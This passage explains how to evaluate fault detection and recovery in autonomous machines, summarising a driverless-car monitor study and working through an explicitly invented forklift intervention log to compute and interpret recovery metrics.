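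When the monitor looked four steps ahead instead of one, the number of fallback takeovers fell from about 17 to about five per run, and the mission success rate rose from 52% to 72%.

Tsai and Hariri report that most of the remaining failures came after the fallback had taken over. It had taken over in all 30 of the failed runs they break down. Of those runs, 24 were failures of driving safety and six were entries into restricted zones. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30.

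Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was the car's limited ability to recover, rather than its ability to detect faults, and they recommend stronger recovery control and replanning. Their conclusion is plausible, since slowing down in a lane does not get a car back to a checkpoint it has missed. But detection was late or absent in nine of the 30 runs, so it also needs improvement. A test that stopped at the intervention could have missed all 30 failures, so testers should continue each test until the mission ends.

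### Measuring recovery in operation

Once a machine is in service, its log can show whether its recoveries work. The table gives an invented log for a driverless forklift during a shift from 08:00 to 12:00.

| Intervention | Return | Minutes in safety mode | Person needed? | Minutes until next intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:20 | 08:22 | 2 | No | 33 |
| 08:55 | 08:58 | 3 | No | 2 |
| 09:00 | 09:04 | 4 | No | 3 |
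| 09:07 | 09:25 | 18 | Yes | 65 |
| 10:30 | 10:31 | 1 | No | 39 |
| 11:10 | 11:18 | 8 | No | 32 |
| 11:50 | None by 12:00 | 10 | Not yet known | None |

Four measures summarise the shift:

- **Time in safety mode:** 46 of 240 minutes, or 19%.
- **Returns per hour:** six returns in four hours, or 1.5.
- **Returns followed by a new intervention within five minutes:** two of six, or 33%.
- **Completed recoveries that needed a person:** one of six, or 17%.

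The measures need to be read together because a forklift that stopped at 08:20 and never moved again would have no returns and no repeated interventions, but would spend 92% of the shift in safety mode. The time in safety mode also has to include the unfinished recovery at 11:50. Otherwise, the figures would omit the worst recoveries because they never end.

The two quick repeats belong to one episode. Between 08:55 and 09:25 the forklift worked for only five minutes, and the trouble ended after a person intervened. An engineer should investigate this episode first, perhaps by looking for an obstruction that the forklift kept returning to.

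The length of the window affects the result. With a one-hour window, five of the six returns would count as failures, although most of the later interventions may have been unrelated to the earlier ones. Even with a five-minute window, some repeats are coincidences. The forklift needed an intervention about every 28 minutes of work, so at a steady rate roughly one return in six would be followed by another intervention within five minutes by chance.

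One shift is also too short for firm conclusions. With two repeats in six returns, the long-run share of returns that lead to a repeat could plausibly be from 4% to 78%. The owner would need logs from many shifts to tell whether a new return condition had reduced that share. The shifts compared should involve similar work, because a busy aisle causes more interventions than an empty one.
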